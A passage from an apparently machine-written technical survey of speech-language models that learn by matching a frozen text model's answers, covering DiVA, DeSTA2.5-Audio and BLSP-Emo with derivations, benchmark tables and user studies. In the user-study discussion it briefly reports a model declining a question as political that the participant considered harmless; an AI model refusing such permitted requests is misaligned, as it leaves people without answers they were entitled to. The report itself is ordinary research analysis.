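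This works only if some setting of the weights makes the states exactly equal on all the training data. A single adapter will not achieve that on about a million clips recorded on home devices, some of them noisy and some containing words that sound alike. Without an exact match, the weights that minimize the distance can differ from those that minimize the divergence.

For example, let the hidden state have two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and let there be two possible first words, one opening a refusal with score $x$ and one opening compliance with score $-x$. The number $y$ affects neither score. The teacher's state is $(0,0)$, so it refuses half the time. Suppose the student can reach only $(1,0)$ or $(0,3)$. At $(1,0)$ the distance from the teacher's state is 1, but the student refuses 88% of the time and the KL divergence is 0.43 nats. At $(0,3)$ the distance is 3, but the student refuses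 exactly as often as the teacher and the divergence is zero. Minimising the state loss therefore selects the state with the larger divergence.

A weaker guarantee survives. The derivation here is this text's own and does not appear in the paper. Write $z_t = Oh_t$ and $z_s = Oh_s$ for the two sets of scores, $\Delta = z_s - z_t$ for their difference, and $A(z) = \log \sum_w e^{z_w}$. Since $\log P(w) = z_w - A(z)$,

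$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t, P_s) = A(z_s) - A(z_t) - P_t \cdot \Delta .$$

The vector $P_t$ is the gradient of $A$ at $z_t$, so the right-hand side is the error in approximating $A$ by its tangent there. By Taylor's theorem this error equals half the second derivative of $A$ in the direction $\Delta$, taken at some point between $z_t$ and $z_s$. For this function the second derivative is a variance, that of the entries of $\Delta$ when words have the probabilities $p$ belonging to the intermediate point:

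$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t, P_s) = \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}_p(\Delta).$$

A quantity confined to an interval of width $r$ has a variance of at most $r^2/4$. The largest and smallest entries of $\Delta$ differ by at most $\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$, so the variance is at most $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/2$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t, P_s) \le \tfrac14 \lVert \Delta \rVert^2 \le \tfrac14 \lVert O \rVert^2 \, \lVert h_s - h_t \rVert^2 ,$$

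where $\lVert O \rVert$ is the greatest factor by which $O$ can stretch a vector. The same argument with the roles exchanged gives the same bound for reverse KL.

In the example $\lVert O \rVert^2 = 2$, so the bound at $(1,0)$ is 0.5, a little above the true divergence of 0.43. At $(0,3)$ the bound is 4.5, but the true divergence is zero. The state loss can therefore be large even when the divergence is zero, but driving the loss towards zero forces the divergence down, even if the loss can't reach zero. By Pinsker's inequality, the total probability of the first words that open a refusal can't shift by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

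For a real model, the actual divergence will usually be far smaller than the bound, because $O$ stretches a difference between the states by the full factor $\lVert O \rVert$ only in its worst direction. If $O$ is a random matrix with 32,000 rows, 4,096 columns and standard normal entries, $\tfrac14\lVert O \rVert^2$ is roughly 15,000, so the states would have to lie within 0.001 of each other for the bound to guarantee a divergence below 0.015 nats.

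The practical argument for the state loss is that it is easy to optimise. Held and colleagues ran a toy experiment in which teacher and student were each a single hidden state and the vocabulary was a random matrix of 32,000 words. They took 100 steps of gradient descent on either the distance between the two states or the KL divergence, at many sizes of hidden state. Minimising the distance gave a lower final KL divergence than minimising the KL divergence itself, and the advantage grew with the size of the state. They attribute this to the KL divergence becoming extremely large when the student gives almost no probability to a word the teacher favours, as happens early in training.

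In the toy experiment, though, the student's state is a free vector that can move anywhere, so an exact match is always possible. The experiment therefore satisfies the condition the lemma depends on. The paper uses it to choose a loss without training full-size models, and does not report a DiVA trained on true KL divergence for comparison.

### What each loss contributes

For comparison with the full system, Held and colleagues trained two more models, each with only one of the losses. The classification column averages results from two emotion tests, a sarcasm test and a humour test. The last column gives the share of translations that were in the language specified in the typed instruction.

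| Training | Question answering | Classification | Translation (BLEU) | Requested language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 55.17 | 48.70 | 13.80 | 74% |
| State loss only | 52.55 | 34.69 | 0.53 | 1.4% |
| Embedding loss only | 35.43 | 32.21 | 0.01 | 0% |

The paper reports 55.17 as DiVA's mean question-answering score over two benchmarks, but that number matches DiVA's score on one of them. The mean of DiVA's published scores is about 54.4. This possible error is too small to affect the pattern.

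The model trained on embeddings alone often produced incoherent text, even when its loss was low. Held and colleagues point out that small differences in input vectors can greatly change a language model's behaviour. The vectors that had no target probably made this worse. No transcript in the test clips was longer than 39 tokens, so with this loss alone about 400 vectors at the start of each input had no target, and Llama had to process them before it reached anything resembling the transcript.

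The model trained on the state loss alone answered spoken questions nearly as well as the full system but could hardly translate, because it replied to the recording whatever the typed instruction was. BLSP had a similar early failure, where an adapter trained on transcripts produced vectors that acted as a command to transcribe. In DiVA, the training target was always the teacher's response to a bare transcript, and an adapter can match it with vectors that amount to "reply to this". The embedding loss makes the end of the input look like ordinary words, which lets Llama apply an instruction to them.

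This matters more for alignment than the translation scores do, because developers often write an assistant's rules into its typed system prompt. An adapter that makes the backbone ignore typed instructions would also make it ignore those rules, even if the model answered ordinary spoken questions well. The embedding loss doesn't fully fix this, since the two versions with weaker adapters were trained with both losses and still scored 0.00 on translation.

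### Questions, emotion and translation

The conference version of the paper compares DiVA with five open speech models. SALMONN and the two Qwen models were trained directly on tasks like those in the tests. BLSP and Ultravox, like DiVA, learned from a text model's responses. The translation column shows the average over seven languages.

| Model | Questions (HeySquad) | Emotion (IEMOCAP) | Emotion (MELD) | Translation (BLEU) |
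|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVA | 55.2 | 50.6 | 41.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 46.2 | 33.4 | 37.7 | 17.0 |
| Qwen-Audio | 45.3 | 9.4 | 3.0 | 15.6 |
| SALMONN | 48.9 | 17.4 | 31.7 | 9.0 |
| BLSP | 46.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 5.0 |
| Ultravox | 43.2 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 5.7 |

DiVA's clearest lead is in answering spoken questions. The HeySquad test set has about 4,000 questions spoken by people, and an automatic measure tuned to agree with human judges scores the answers. On a second set, which has the same 494 questions recorded in ten regional accents of English, DiVA scored between 51.9% and 55.2% and beat every competing model on every accent.

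Part of DiVA's lead comes from its text model, Llama 3. To estimate how much, Held and colleagues built cascades from Whisper and several text models. The Llama 3 cascade beat the Qwen cascade by 3.8 to 5.5 points, depending on the accent, while DiVA beat Qwen2-Audio by 9.8 to 11.2. Around half of DiVA's lead over Qwen2-Audio could therefore come from Llama 3 being the better text model. The comparison leaves out SALMONN, the strongest rival on these questions, which DiVA beat by only 6.5 to 8.2 points. Held and colleagues also report only the differences between cascades, so readers can't tell how far DiVA falls short of Llama 3 reading the same questions.

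*Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, comes closer to that comparison. It tested DiVA against a cascade of Whisper-large-v2 and Llama 3 8B Instruct. On speech question answering, DiVA scored 50.5 and the cascade 56.5, and this time Qwen2-Audio beat both with 62.3. On spoken instructions, DiVA scored 66.6, Qwen2-Audio 62.6 and the cascade 54.4. A model that only copied its backbone should not beat a cascade using that backbone by 12 points, so these scores must depend heavily on the format of the test. DiVA got 83% of words wrong when told to transcribe, against 25% for the cascade, perhaps because it was trained only to reply.

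Held and colleagues also read 50 answers per model to check whether the model had attempted the question. Qwen-Audio transcribed the question instead of answering it in 30% of cases, SALMONN in 8%, Qwen2-Audio in 4% and DiVA in none. The gap between Qwen-Audio and DiVA is evidence of forgetting in Qwen-Audio, but 4% of 50 is two answers, too few to separate Qwen2-Audio from DiVA.

DiVA's emotion results, which look surprising for a model that never saw an emotion label, may owe more to words than to voices. The paper notes that many lines in the two datasets have an emotion that is plain from the text. Some rivals also did badly because they gave nearly every clip the same label, as Qwen-Audio did when it labelled more than 90% of clips as sad. When Li and colleagues tested emotion with three differently worded prompts and a measure that weights all emotions equally, DiVA scored 25.2, the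 cascade 24.0 and random guessing 25.0. The cascade has no access to tone, so these results give no evidence that DiVA uses it.

Tone matters more for detecting sarcasm and humour. On yes-or-no questions, DiVA was right 52.6% of the time for sarcasm and 50.2% for humour, about the same as guessing.

In translation, DiVA beat every other model on Tamil and Turkish and came close to Qwen2-Audio on Arabic, German and Indonesian. It fell far behind only on Chinese and Japanese. Without those two languages, DiVA's average is 15.6 and Qwen2-Audio's is 16.2. Qwen-Audio had trained on more than 3,700 hours of speech translation from the same collection as the test, more speech than DiVA used in all its training. DiVA had a smaller advantage because its training data and the test recordings both come from Common Voice.

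### Faults that came with the backbone

DiVA's trouble translating into Chinese and Japanese began in Llama 3. When asked in writing to translate into these languages, Llama 3 has a strong tendency to use Latin letters (pinyin or romaji) instead of the native script used in the reference translations, and DiVA does the same. A language detector identified only 28% of DiVA's Japanese translations as Japanese and 60% of its Chinese translations as Chinese, compared with 96% for Tamil. Ultravox, which is also based on Llama 3, scored very low on both languages too.

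In the 2024 preprint, Held and colleagues write that Llama 3 will almost always find a way to argue that a text is humorous, even when it is obviously serious. DiVA answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on both the humour and sarcasm tests. This explains its scores, because answering "yes" to everything earns about 50% when half the clips are sarcastic or funny. The conference version of the paper leaves this passage out.

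Such faults are better evidence of inheritance than most of the successes. Any competent model could answer a general-knowledge question well, but spelling Japanese in Latin letters is a peculiarity of Llama 3, and nothing in DiVA's English training data could have taught it. Still, the evidence is mainly about the frozen weights, because in both cases a typed instruction accompanied the recording and Llama processed it with its original weights. A tendency to answer "yes" to a typed question about humour would appear even if the audio vectors carried very little information. The paper also describes Llama 3's behaviour on text without measuring how often it occurs, so we don't know how closely the two rates agree.

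The text model's mistaken refusals would also carry over to DiVA, as they could to AudioChatLlama. Held and colleagues acknowledge that the speech model inherits the text model's biases and limitations, but consider this acceptable while text models are improving quickly. Anyone who later fixed such a fault in the text model would have to retrain the adapter to match the new version.

### The user study

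Benchmarks like these give little evidence of whether people would like the assistant, so Held and colleagues had 53 people compare DiVA with Qwen2-Audio. The participants came from Prolific, a site for recruiting people for paid studies, and all had used AI chatbots or voice assistants before. Each recorded something they would say to an AI assistant, with no suggested topics, and then saw a written answer from each model, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each person could vote at most ten times.

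DiVA won 374 of 522 votes, or 72%. Votes from the same person aren't independent, so counting people gives a more reliable estimate. Of the 53 participants, 41 (77%) preferred DiVA for most of their requests. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 87%.

DiVA's result is relevant to alignment because DiVA used no speech preference data, yet it beat a model that did. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Alibaba's team pretrained that model on many audio tasks, tuned it on a curated set of instructions, and then applied direct preference optimisation, using answers to audio inputs that people had marked as good or bad. DiVA's win doesn't necessarily mean that response matching works better than preference training on speech.

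The study can't support that conclusion, because the two systems differ in nearly everything else. Qwen2-Audio's backbone is Qwen-7B, from 2023, while DiVA's is Llama 3 8B Instruct, and in the cascade comparison those two families scored several points apart on question answering alone. Qwen2-Audio was also trained to describe music and everyday sounds, which none of these users needed to ask about. Chu and colleagues credit preference training with better factuality and behaviour, but publish no scores for the model before that step. A user who disliked Qwen2-Audio's answer might have been reacting to the backbone, the mixture of audio tasks or the preference training, and the vote doesn't show which.

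Voters' explanations in the later, larger study by Li and colleagues suggest that style also confounds the result. That study used almost the same design, with 484 participants, about 7,500 votes and six systems. In a sample of 100 explanations, 31% mentioned how detailed the answer was, 24% how helpful it was, 12% whether it was in the right language, 11% its accuracy and 11% how human it seemed. The participants all lived in the United States, and the Qwen models sometimes replied to them in Chinese. DiVA has an English-speaking backbone, so it would gain from this whatever its training method.

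The paper's other main claim, that DiVA used over 100 times less training compute than Qwen2-Audio, needs a similar caution. The amount of training audio differs by about that factor, at 3,500 hours against more than 370,000. However, DiVA's figure leaves out the work Meta had already done to align Llama 3. Response matching avoids collecting human preferences again for speech, but it still depends on someone having collected them for text.

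### Looking for a fairer comparison

The larger study includes one comparison between systems with almost the same backbone, the Llama 3 cascade and DiVA. Voters could also choose Qwen2-Audio, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Typhoon, a model built for Thai and English. Li and colleagues fitted the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength $p_i$ and predicts that system $i$ beats system $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. The cascade came first and DiVA second, ahead of all the commercial models.

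The order of the top two systems matters most for the question of inheritance, because both run on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Voters were largely comparing two ways of giving speech to the same text model, and they preferred the one that uses a written transcript. DiVA evidently kept most, but not all, of what people liked about Llama 3's answers. It had little chance to gain anything from hearing the voice, because the requests seldom depended on it. Of 100 recordings the researchers listened to, half asked for knowledge, and the rest were mostly requests for advice, small talk and tasks.

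DiVA's ranking above GPT-4o is less informative. OpenAI tuned GPT-4o to speak its answers, but participants read them, which Li and colleagues warn probably lowered its rank. They add that people who use an assistant for months might speak to it more emotionally than paid volunteers do in ten recordings, and that commercial models may have been designed for such use.

Neither study isolates the effect of preference training on speech. A fair test would train two copies of one backbone, one by response matching and the other on ranked answers to recordings, and ask the same users to compare them. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* comes closer, since it applies preference training to a model that has already learned to match text, but its purpose was to change the style of the answers to suit listening.

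Neither study counted refusals of harmful requests, which VoiceBench later tested in DiVA. When voters mentioned refusals in their explanations, they held them against the model. One participant rejected an answer because the model had declined a question as political when the participant thought it wasn't. People who ask an assistant about brine shrimp or the weather reward it for answering, so a high win rate among them doesn't show whether DiVA kept Llama 3's refusals in the change from text to speech.

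## DeSTA2.5-Audio: who writes the target, and what it is told about the voice

DiVA's targets, like those of BLSP and AudioChatLlama, came from transcripts. The text models that wrote them received no sign of a speaker's mood beyond the words, so their answers could not teach a speech model about the voice. For DeSTA2.5-Audio, Lu and colleagues turn each recording into a written description, which contains the words along with labels such as emotion, pitch and speaking speed, and ask the backbone text model a question about it. They then train only the adapter until the frozen backbone gives the same answer when it receives the recording instead. They also tested whether it matters which text model writes the answers, which earlier projects had mostly taken for granted.

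### What a transcript-only teacher can teach

Let $s$ be a recording, $x(s)$ its transcript and $i$ a typed instruction that may come with it. The text model gives the reply $y$ to the transcript with probability $q(y \mid x(s), i)$. Response matching looks for the speech model $p$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{s,i}\Big[-\sum_y q(y \mid x(s), i)\,\log p(y \mid s, i)\Big].$$

As with BLSP-KD's loss, this is smallest when the forward KL divergence between $q$ and $p$ is zero for every recording, so the best possible student is

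$$p^*(y \mid s, i) = q(y \mid x(s), i).$$

The right-hand side depends on the recording only through its transcript, so two recordings of the same sentence, one sobbed and one laughed, must get the same distribution over answers. Billa's acoustic surplus, $I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$, is therefore zero when $Y$ is the student's own answer. If an unclear recording could match several transcripts, the optimum is an average of the teacher's answers to them, and tone can matter only as a clue to the words. Copying one saved reply, as BLSP does, changes $q$ but not the conclusion, because the saved reply is also a function of the transcript.

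Training penalizes a student that responds to tone, which pushes it towards ignoring tone it could detect. Suppose a recording of someone saying "If not me, then who?" comes with a typed question about how the speaker feels. From the words alone, the text model answers "sad" with probability 0.3 and "determined" with probability 0.7. A student that responds to tone answers "sad" with probability 0.95 for a tearful recording and 0.05 for a cheerful one. Its forward KL divergence from the teacher is 1.50 nats on the first and 0.32 on the second, while a student that ignores the voice can reach zero on both.

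Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the same argument and test it in *Batched Speech Decisions Without Decoding*. They joined a frozen speech encoder to a frozen Qwen3-32B and trained only the adapter, on 32,000 real utterances, to match the backbone's answers to the transcripts. Some of the training questions asked for the speaker's gender. After 6,000 steps the model named the gender correctly in only 53% of 800 test recordings, although its loss had kept falling. Neither a fivefold higher learning rate nor a restart from a random adapter made a difference, and accuracy was only 56% even on the training recordings. The speech model had also picked up the text model's bias toward guessing male, and was right for about 80% of the men and 30% of the women.

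The adapter's output already contained information about gender, since simple classifiers that Jin and colleagues trained on it predicted gender with at least 96% accuracy. When they kept the data and schedule the same but trained on the correct answer letters from the dataset's labels instead of the text model's answers, accuracy rose to 88% or 89%, depending on the adapter's design. This is no longer response matching, and it taught only the cue it covered, so models trained on gender stayed at chance on emotion. Emotion training also lowered scores by 6 to 10 points on a set of 100 spoken questions about general content.

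Other groups describe the same neglect in finished models. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reports that audio models encode tone strongly in the speech encoder but often do not use it later. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training centred on content. DiVA's near-chance emotion scores fit the pattern. However, the optimum constrains only the wording of an answer, so a model that speaks aloud can still vary its voice. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) found that distillation from a text-only teacher left the emotion in spoken output largely intact, but did not test whether the words had become more neutral.

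### Describing the voice in words

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had tried descriptions on a small scale in *DeSTA2*, with 155 hours of speech. They turned each recording into a "seed transcript" containing the time span, the words and bracketed labels such as "Gender: Female, Emotion: Happy". The labels covered up to twelve attributes, including age, accent, volume and background noise. Some came from the datasets' annotators and others from specialised recognisers. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered the same question about each seed transcript, "What can you hear from the audio?", and its answer became the training target.

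DeSTA2.5-Audio extends this to 7,000 hours of audio from 50 public datasets, including 5,400 hours of speech, 1,000 of everyday sounds and 500 of music. A recording of a helicopter, for instance, becomes a bracketed sentence describing a helicopter vibrating loudly. The paper replaces the single question with a pool of 7,000 prompts, including requests to describe the clip, role-play prompts, and open questions such as where the clip was recorded. Lu and colleagues randomly paired each clip with several prompts and had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer them all, producing 5 million training examples. They report that a single graphics processor can generate such a set within a day.

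In one DeSTA2.5-Audio example, the description of "If not me, then who?" adds that the speaker is a sad woman talking slowly and very quietly. Asked to briefly describe the core of the clip, Llama wrote of "a melancholic, introspective tone" and of someone questioning their identity and purpose. If the same woman said the line cheerfully, quickly and at full volume, a teacher that sees only the transcript would write the same reply to both versions. Given a description that says "Happy", Llama would be more likely to write about a woman eager to volunteer.

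In the notation above, a description $d(s)$ replaces the transcript. If the labels can be read off the recording with certainty, the best student is $p^*(y \mid s,i) = q(y \mid d(s), i)$, which does vary with the voice. Suppose the teacher outputs "sad" with probability 0.95 when the label is sad and 0.05 when it is happy, and the two labels are equally common. A student that ignores the voice can then do no better than output "sad" half the time, which adds 0.49 nats per recording to its loss. Training therefore favors a student that distinguishes the two voices, which it previously penalized.

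The results on voice-related tasks suggest that the adapter learned such distinctions. On the tasks about tone and similar cues in Dynamic-SUPERB, a benchmark of 48 speech classification tasks, DeSTA2.5-Audio scored 63.7 and a cascade of Whisper and the same Llama scored 40.5. When Lu and colleagues also gave the cascade DeSTA2.5-Audio's caption of each clip, the cascade's score rose only to 45.9. The adapter's vectors evidently carry more information than one written caption, even though all of the training targets came from written descriptions.

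The speech model also learns the mistakes in the descriptions. Grinberg and Shahmohammadi (2026), in *ALARM*, criticise Lu and colleagues for filling gaps in the datasets' labels by machine and for drawing prompts at random without checking that the description contains the answer. If the backbone is asked about background noise and the description does not mention any, it may make something up, and the speech model then learns to do the same. Lu and colleagues report that on unfamiliar tasks DeSTA2.5-Audio often replies that it lacks the information, which they attribute partly to Llama's own habits. Both can be true, since a text model asked an unanswerable question sometimes declines and sometimes guesses. For their own data, Grinberg and Shahmohammadi had a larger model draft 20 questions for each clip and discard those that could not be answered from the clip's description.

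Labels for gender, age and accent could also teach the speech model to treat speakers differently. If Llama's answer to a request changes with the speaker's labeled gender, age or accent, training pushes the adapter to reproduce that difference. A student trained to match answers to the transcript alone would, at its optimum, respond to the same words in the same way whatever the speaker's accent. Different treatment might be right for a child's voice and wrong for an accent, and the DeSTA2.5 experiments do not examine either case.

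### BLSP-Emo: replying to the emotion

In *BLSP-Emo*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had already put one label, emotion, into the teacher's prompt. They began with a speech model built on Qwen-7B-Chat that had learned to match transcripts, as in BLSP-KD. They then took about 70,000 English and Chinese utterances with emotion labels and asked Qwen to continue each transcript in a way that reflected the named emotion. The speech model was trained to produce the same continuation from the recording, with an instruction that mentioned the conveyed emotion but did not name it. In this second stage they also trained the speech encoder, an auxiliary emotion classifier and small additions to Qwen that act only on speech input.

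In the RAVDESS recordings, actors speak the same neutral sentences in different emotions, so the test comes close to directly checking the transcript-only optimum. Qwen, given the true transcripts, identified the emotion in 11.1% of clips, and the speech model scored the same before the emotion stage. Neutral clips make up that same share of the set (96 of 864), so both models presumably labelled every clip neutral. After the emotion stage, the speech model scored 72.0%.

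Wang and colleagues also wanted the replies to change with the speaker's emotion. They had a synthetic voice speak 400 written instructions in different emotions, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 10 for quality and for empathy. The finished model scored 8.8 for quality and 7.7 for empathy, compared with 8.9 and 7.4 for Qwen given the instructions as text. The gain in empathy is small, perhaps because so many instructions call for the same answer in any mood. Another version, trained to name the emotion instead of continuing the text, named it correctly 80.3% of the time but scored only 1.9 for quality. It could no longer follow spoken instructions, much as transcription training had ruined the first attempt at BLSP.

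### Counting followed instructions

An adapter that conveys the voice is of little use for alignment if the backbone stops following instructions. *Speech-IFEval* (Lu, Kuan and Lee, 2025) measures instruction following separately from audio understanding. It combines a recording and a typed task, such as transcription or naming an emotion, with a constraint unrelated to the sound, such as answering only in capital letters, using valid JSON or including the word "spicy". A program checks whether the answer meets the constraint, and GPT-4o judges the cases where the instruction is to reason step by step. The instruction-following rate (IFrate) is the average over three groups: closed questions, creative writing and step-by-step reasoning.

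Different backbones follow instructions to different degrees, so each speech model has its own reference: the same backbone reading a transcript, with emotion and gender labels added by specialised recognisers. The forgetting score is the relative change,

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{IFrate}_{\text{speech}} - \text{IFrate}_{\text{text}}}{\text{IFrate}_{\text{text}}},$$

in per cent, so that a negative score is a loss.

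| Speech model | Backbone | IFrate, speech model | IFrate, backbone on text | Δ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Llama 3.1 8B | 93.89 | 93.52 | +0.40 |
| DeSTA2 | Llama 3 8B | 89.23 | 92.53 | −3.57 |
| DiVA | Llama 3 8B | 76.13 | 92.53 | −17.73 |
| BLSP-Emo | Qwen-7B-Chat | 60.20 | 73.34 | −17.92 |
| SALMONN | Vicuna 13B | 36.89 | 74.07 | −50.20 |

DeSTA2.5-Audio follows typed constraints as well as its backbone does. SALMONN, which was trained on labelled speech tasks, follows half as many as its backbone. DiVA gets worse at some constraints but not others, even though its backbone is frozen and its targets came from that backbone. It followed the capital-letters rule 96% of the time, about as often as Llama 3, but wrote the required number of bullet points only 33% of the time, compared with 95% for Llama 3. DiVA's training contained no typed instructions, while both DeSTA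 models were trained on recordings with a typed prompt attached.

The score measures only one part of alignment, the part that is easier to keep. The constraints are typed, so a frozen backbone processes them with its original weights, and a model that ignored the recording could still score well. The test includes no harmful requests.

### Changing only the author

DeSTA2.5-Audio differs from SALMONN in too many ways for these scores to show what protected it. For a cleaner test, Lu and colleagues took 500,000 of their examples and changed the model that wrote the answers, keeping the recordings, descriptions and prompts fixed. They trained each version for ten epochs with the same settings. In some versions they also added LoRA, small trainable additions to the backbone's layers that let it adapt.

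The table gives scores on three audio benchmarks and the forgetting score. MMAU has multiple-choice questions about speech, sounds and music. SAKURA-Multi requires the model to recognise something in the audio and then reason about it, for example to decide whether the animal in the recording is a mammal. As before, the perplexities are those of the answers under the backbone.

| Backbone | Author of the answers | Perplexity | Dynamic-SUPERB | MMAU | SAKURA-Multi | Δ (%) |
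|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | itself | 1.61 | 66.10 | 54.40 | 61.25 | −2.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 2.20 | 69.44 | 52.00 | 67.35 | −4.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 3.54 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | 4.85 | 58.18 | 47.50 | 32.25 | −2.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | itself | 1.27 | 69.94 | 57.30 | 68.65 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA | itself | 1.61 | 66.52 | 55.50 | 64.85 | −2.52 |
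| Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA | Qwen2.5 7B | 3.54 | 69.43 | 55.60 | 52.85 | −10.11 |

With Qwen's answers as targets, Llama's output degenerated into repetition and nonsense after the fourth epoch. Qwen learned well from the same answers, so the answers themselves were not the problem. With Gemma's answers, Llama improved for a while and then stalled at a lower level.

Lu and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two tasks, connecting sounds to meanings and imitating the style of whoever wrote the answers. When the backbone writes its own answers, only the first task remains. The perplexities roughly indicate the size of the second. Going from 1.61 to 3.54 with Qwen's answers adds 0.79 nats per token to the loss, and even an adapter that conveyed every description perfectly would start with that excess. Because Llama's weights are frozen, the adapter can reduce the excess only by finding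 audio vectors that make Llama write like Qwen. The excess is 1.10 nats for Gemma's answers and 0.31 for the larger Llama's.

Perplexity doesn't predict the damage in detail, because Gemma's answers had the higher perplexity yet caused no collapse. The experiment also doesn't show that a model's own answers are always the best training targets. Training on answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave higher scores than training on the small Llama's own answers on two of the three benchmarks, but lower scores on MMAU and on instruction following. With one published result per condition, differences of two or three points are hard to interpret.

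The LoRA versions are more informative about alignment. With a frozen backbone, training on Gemma's answers damaged performance on audio tasks but hardly affected instruction following, with a loss of 2.79% against 2.15% for Llama's own answers. With LoRA, training on Qwen's answers no longer caused a collapse and the scores on Dynamic-SUPERB and MMAU were good, but the forgetting score fell to −10.11 and SAKURA-Multi dropped by 12 points compared with LoRA training on Llama's own answers. A backbone that can change picks up the behavior of the model that wrote the targets and loses some of its own. SALMONN's results are consistent with this. When Lu and colleagues reduced its LoRA additions to an eighth of their strength at test time, its forgetting score recovered from −50.20 to −8.12, but its accuracy on speaker gender fell from 72.5% to 1.5%. If the behavior picked up includes refusals,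 a Llama-based assistant trained on Qwen's answers might end up refusing what Qwen refuses, though the comparison did not count refusals.

BLSP-Emo independently supports this. When Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT rather than Qwen write the emotional continuations, quality fell from 8.8 to 6.1 and empathy from 7.7 to 6.0.

### The same author under a different prompt

It is not enough for the right model to write the training targets. In the DeSTA2 study, Lu and colleagues also had Llama 3 8B write captions under a system prompt that prescribed how to write them, and trained a speech model on those captions. It scored 7.2 on Dynamic-SUPERB, compared with 56.8 for the model trained on Llama's free answers to the fixed question. Llama wrote both sets of targets, but the captions were not what it would have written in reply to the prompt that the speech model saw in training. The model trained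 on captions tended to ignore instructions and produce captions, which the benchmark counts as wrong. Copying the seed transcript scored 33.1.

The variety of prompts matters as well. When one fixed question replaced the pool, the 500,000-example model's score on SAKURA-Multi fell from 61.25 to 49.85. In *Alignment Is All You Need*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) instead drop the prompt, as AzeroS did for speech. They give the backbone only a caption, save its reply, and train a small projector so that the backbone produces the same text from the audio. They argue that if a recording and its caption lead to the same replies without an instruction, they will do so under every instruction, but this doesn't follow in general. If the backbone's free reply never mentions pitch, the replies to a recording and its caption can match exactly while the model still fails a question about pitch. DiVA's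 version with only the state loss learned to match Llama on bare transcripts but could hardly translate on request. In practice, Zhou and colleagues rely on rich replies and varied audio to close such gaps, and they report scores equal to or better than those of heavily post-trained models on four audio benchmarks.

Backbones that write out their reasoning before answering pose a different problem. Grinberg and Shahmohammadi found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, given a description of a clip, began its reasoning by noting that it had an audio snippet with metadata. A speech model trained on such text learns to talk about sounds as if it had read a description of them. A stricter system prompt did not help, because the model discussed the prompt's rules in its reasoning. Instead, they had the same frozen model rewrite its reasoning and answer as though it had listened to the clip. The backbone still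 writes the text, but in response to a different prompt from the one used in training, the kind of mismatch that harmed the DeSTA2 captions.

How the target answers are sampled also affects what the student inherits. For DeSTA2.5-Audio, Lu and colleagues sampled Llama's answers at a temperature of 0.05, which raises every next-word probability to the twentieth power before rescaling. A backbone that refuses a borderline request 40% of the time and otherwise complies would refuse about 0.03% of the time at this setting, so the flaw that BLSP-KD was designed to fix returns. DeSTA2 used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

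### A transcript in the input

When a detector finds speech in a clip, DeSTA2.5-Audio transcribes it with Whisper and gives the backbone the transcript as ordinary word vectors, after the 64 vectors from the adapter. Speech clips came with transcripts in training too, so the adapter has little need to convey the words and can specialise in the other information in the audio.

Part of the model's closeness to its text mode must come from the transcript, since on spoken content the model is a cascade with an extra channel for the voice. How much is unknown, because Lu and colleagues publish no version without the transcript. The gap between DeSTA2, which also receives a transcript, and DiVA, which does not, is consistent with a large effect, but those models differ in many other ways. The transcript helps the model inherit refusals, as it does in any cascade.

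It also brings back the recogniser's mistakes. Grinberg and Shahmohammadi point out that a background television can add stray words to the input, and that the detector can miss speech in a noisy recording. Their own model uses several audio encoders and no transcript, and it scored 73.7 on the speech questions of MMAU's full test, compared with 71.9 for DeSTA2.5-Audio. So good speech understanding doesn't require a transcript, though their backbone also reasons before answering.

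In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) instead make the input as much like text as they can. Their model, TextPro-SLM, uses a modified Whisper to produce a transcript and, for each of its tokens, a vector describing how the speaker said it. To keep information about the sound in these vectors, they trained Whisper to reconstruct the original recording's spectrum from the words and vectors together. The backbone, Qwen2.5, receives the transcript as ordinary text, preceded by a single vector that is the average of the others.

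On six sets of spoken questions, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 82.5%, 0.7 points below Qwen2.5 reading the questions as text. Unmodified Qwen2.5, given the same transcripts without the extra vector, was 3.6 points below, and DiVA was 36.4 points below its own backbone. Cui and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning the backbone on the recogniser's output helped their model. The gap averaged 5 points on mathematics and reached 10.9 on college-level problems. A single vector was enough for good results on the voice tasks, with 60.5% on emotion, 88.6% on gender and 64.9% on age. Inserting more vectors among the words raised the average on these tasks by only one point.

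TextPro-SLM learned content by reproducing Qwen's replies to transcripts of synthetic speech, and learned about voices separately, from labelled recordings and captions. The transcript-only optimum applies to the content training, so the best student ignores the prosody vector when it answers an ordinary request. The model can identify an angry speaker when asked, but nothing in its training teaches it to answer an angry request differently. Wang and colleagues had tried nearly the same combination in a comparison for BLSP-Emo, where they trained a model on neutral continuations and emotion recognition together. That model recognised 71.5% of the RAVDESS emotions, almost as many as BLSP-Emo, but scored 7.2 for empathy, close to the 7.1 of the model with no emotion training.

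### What no description holds

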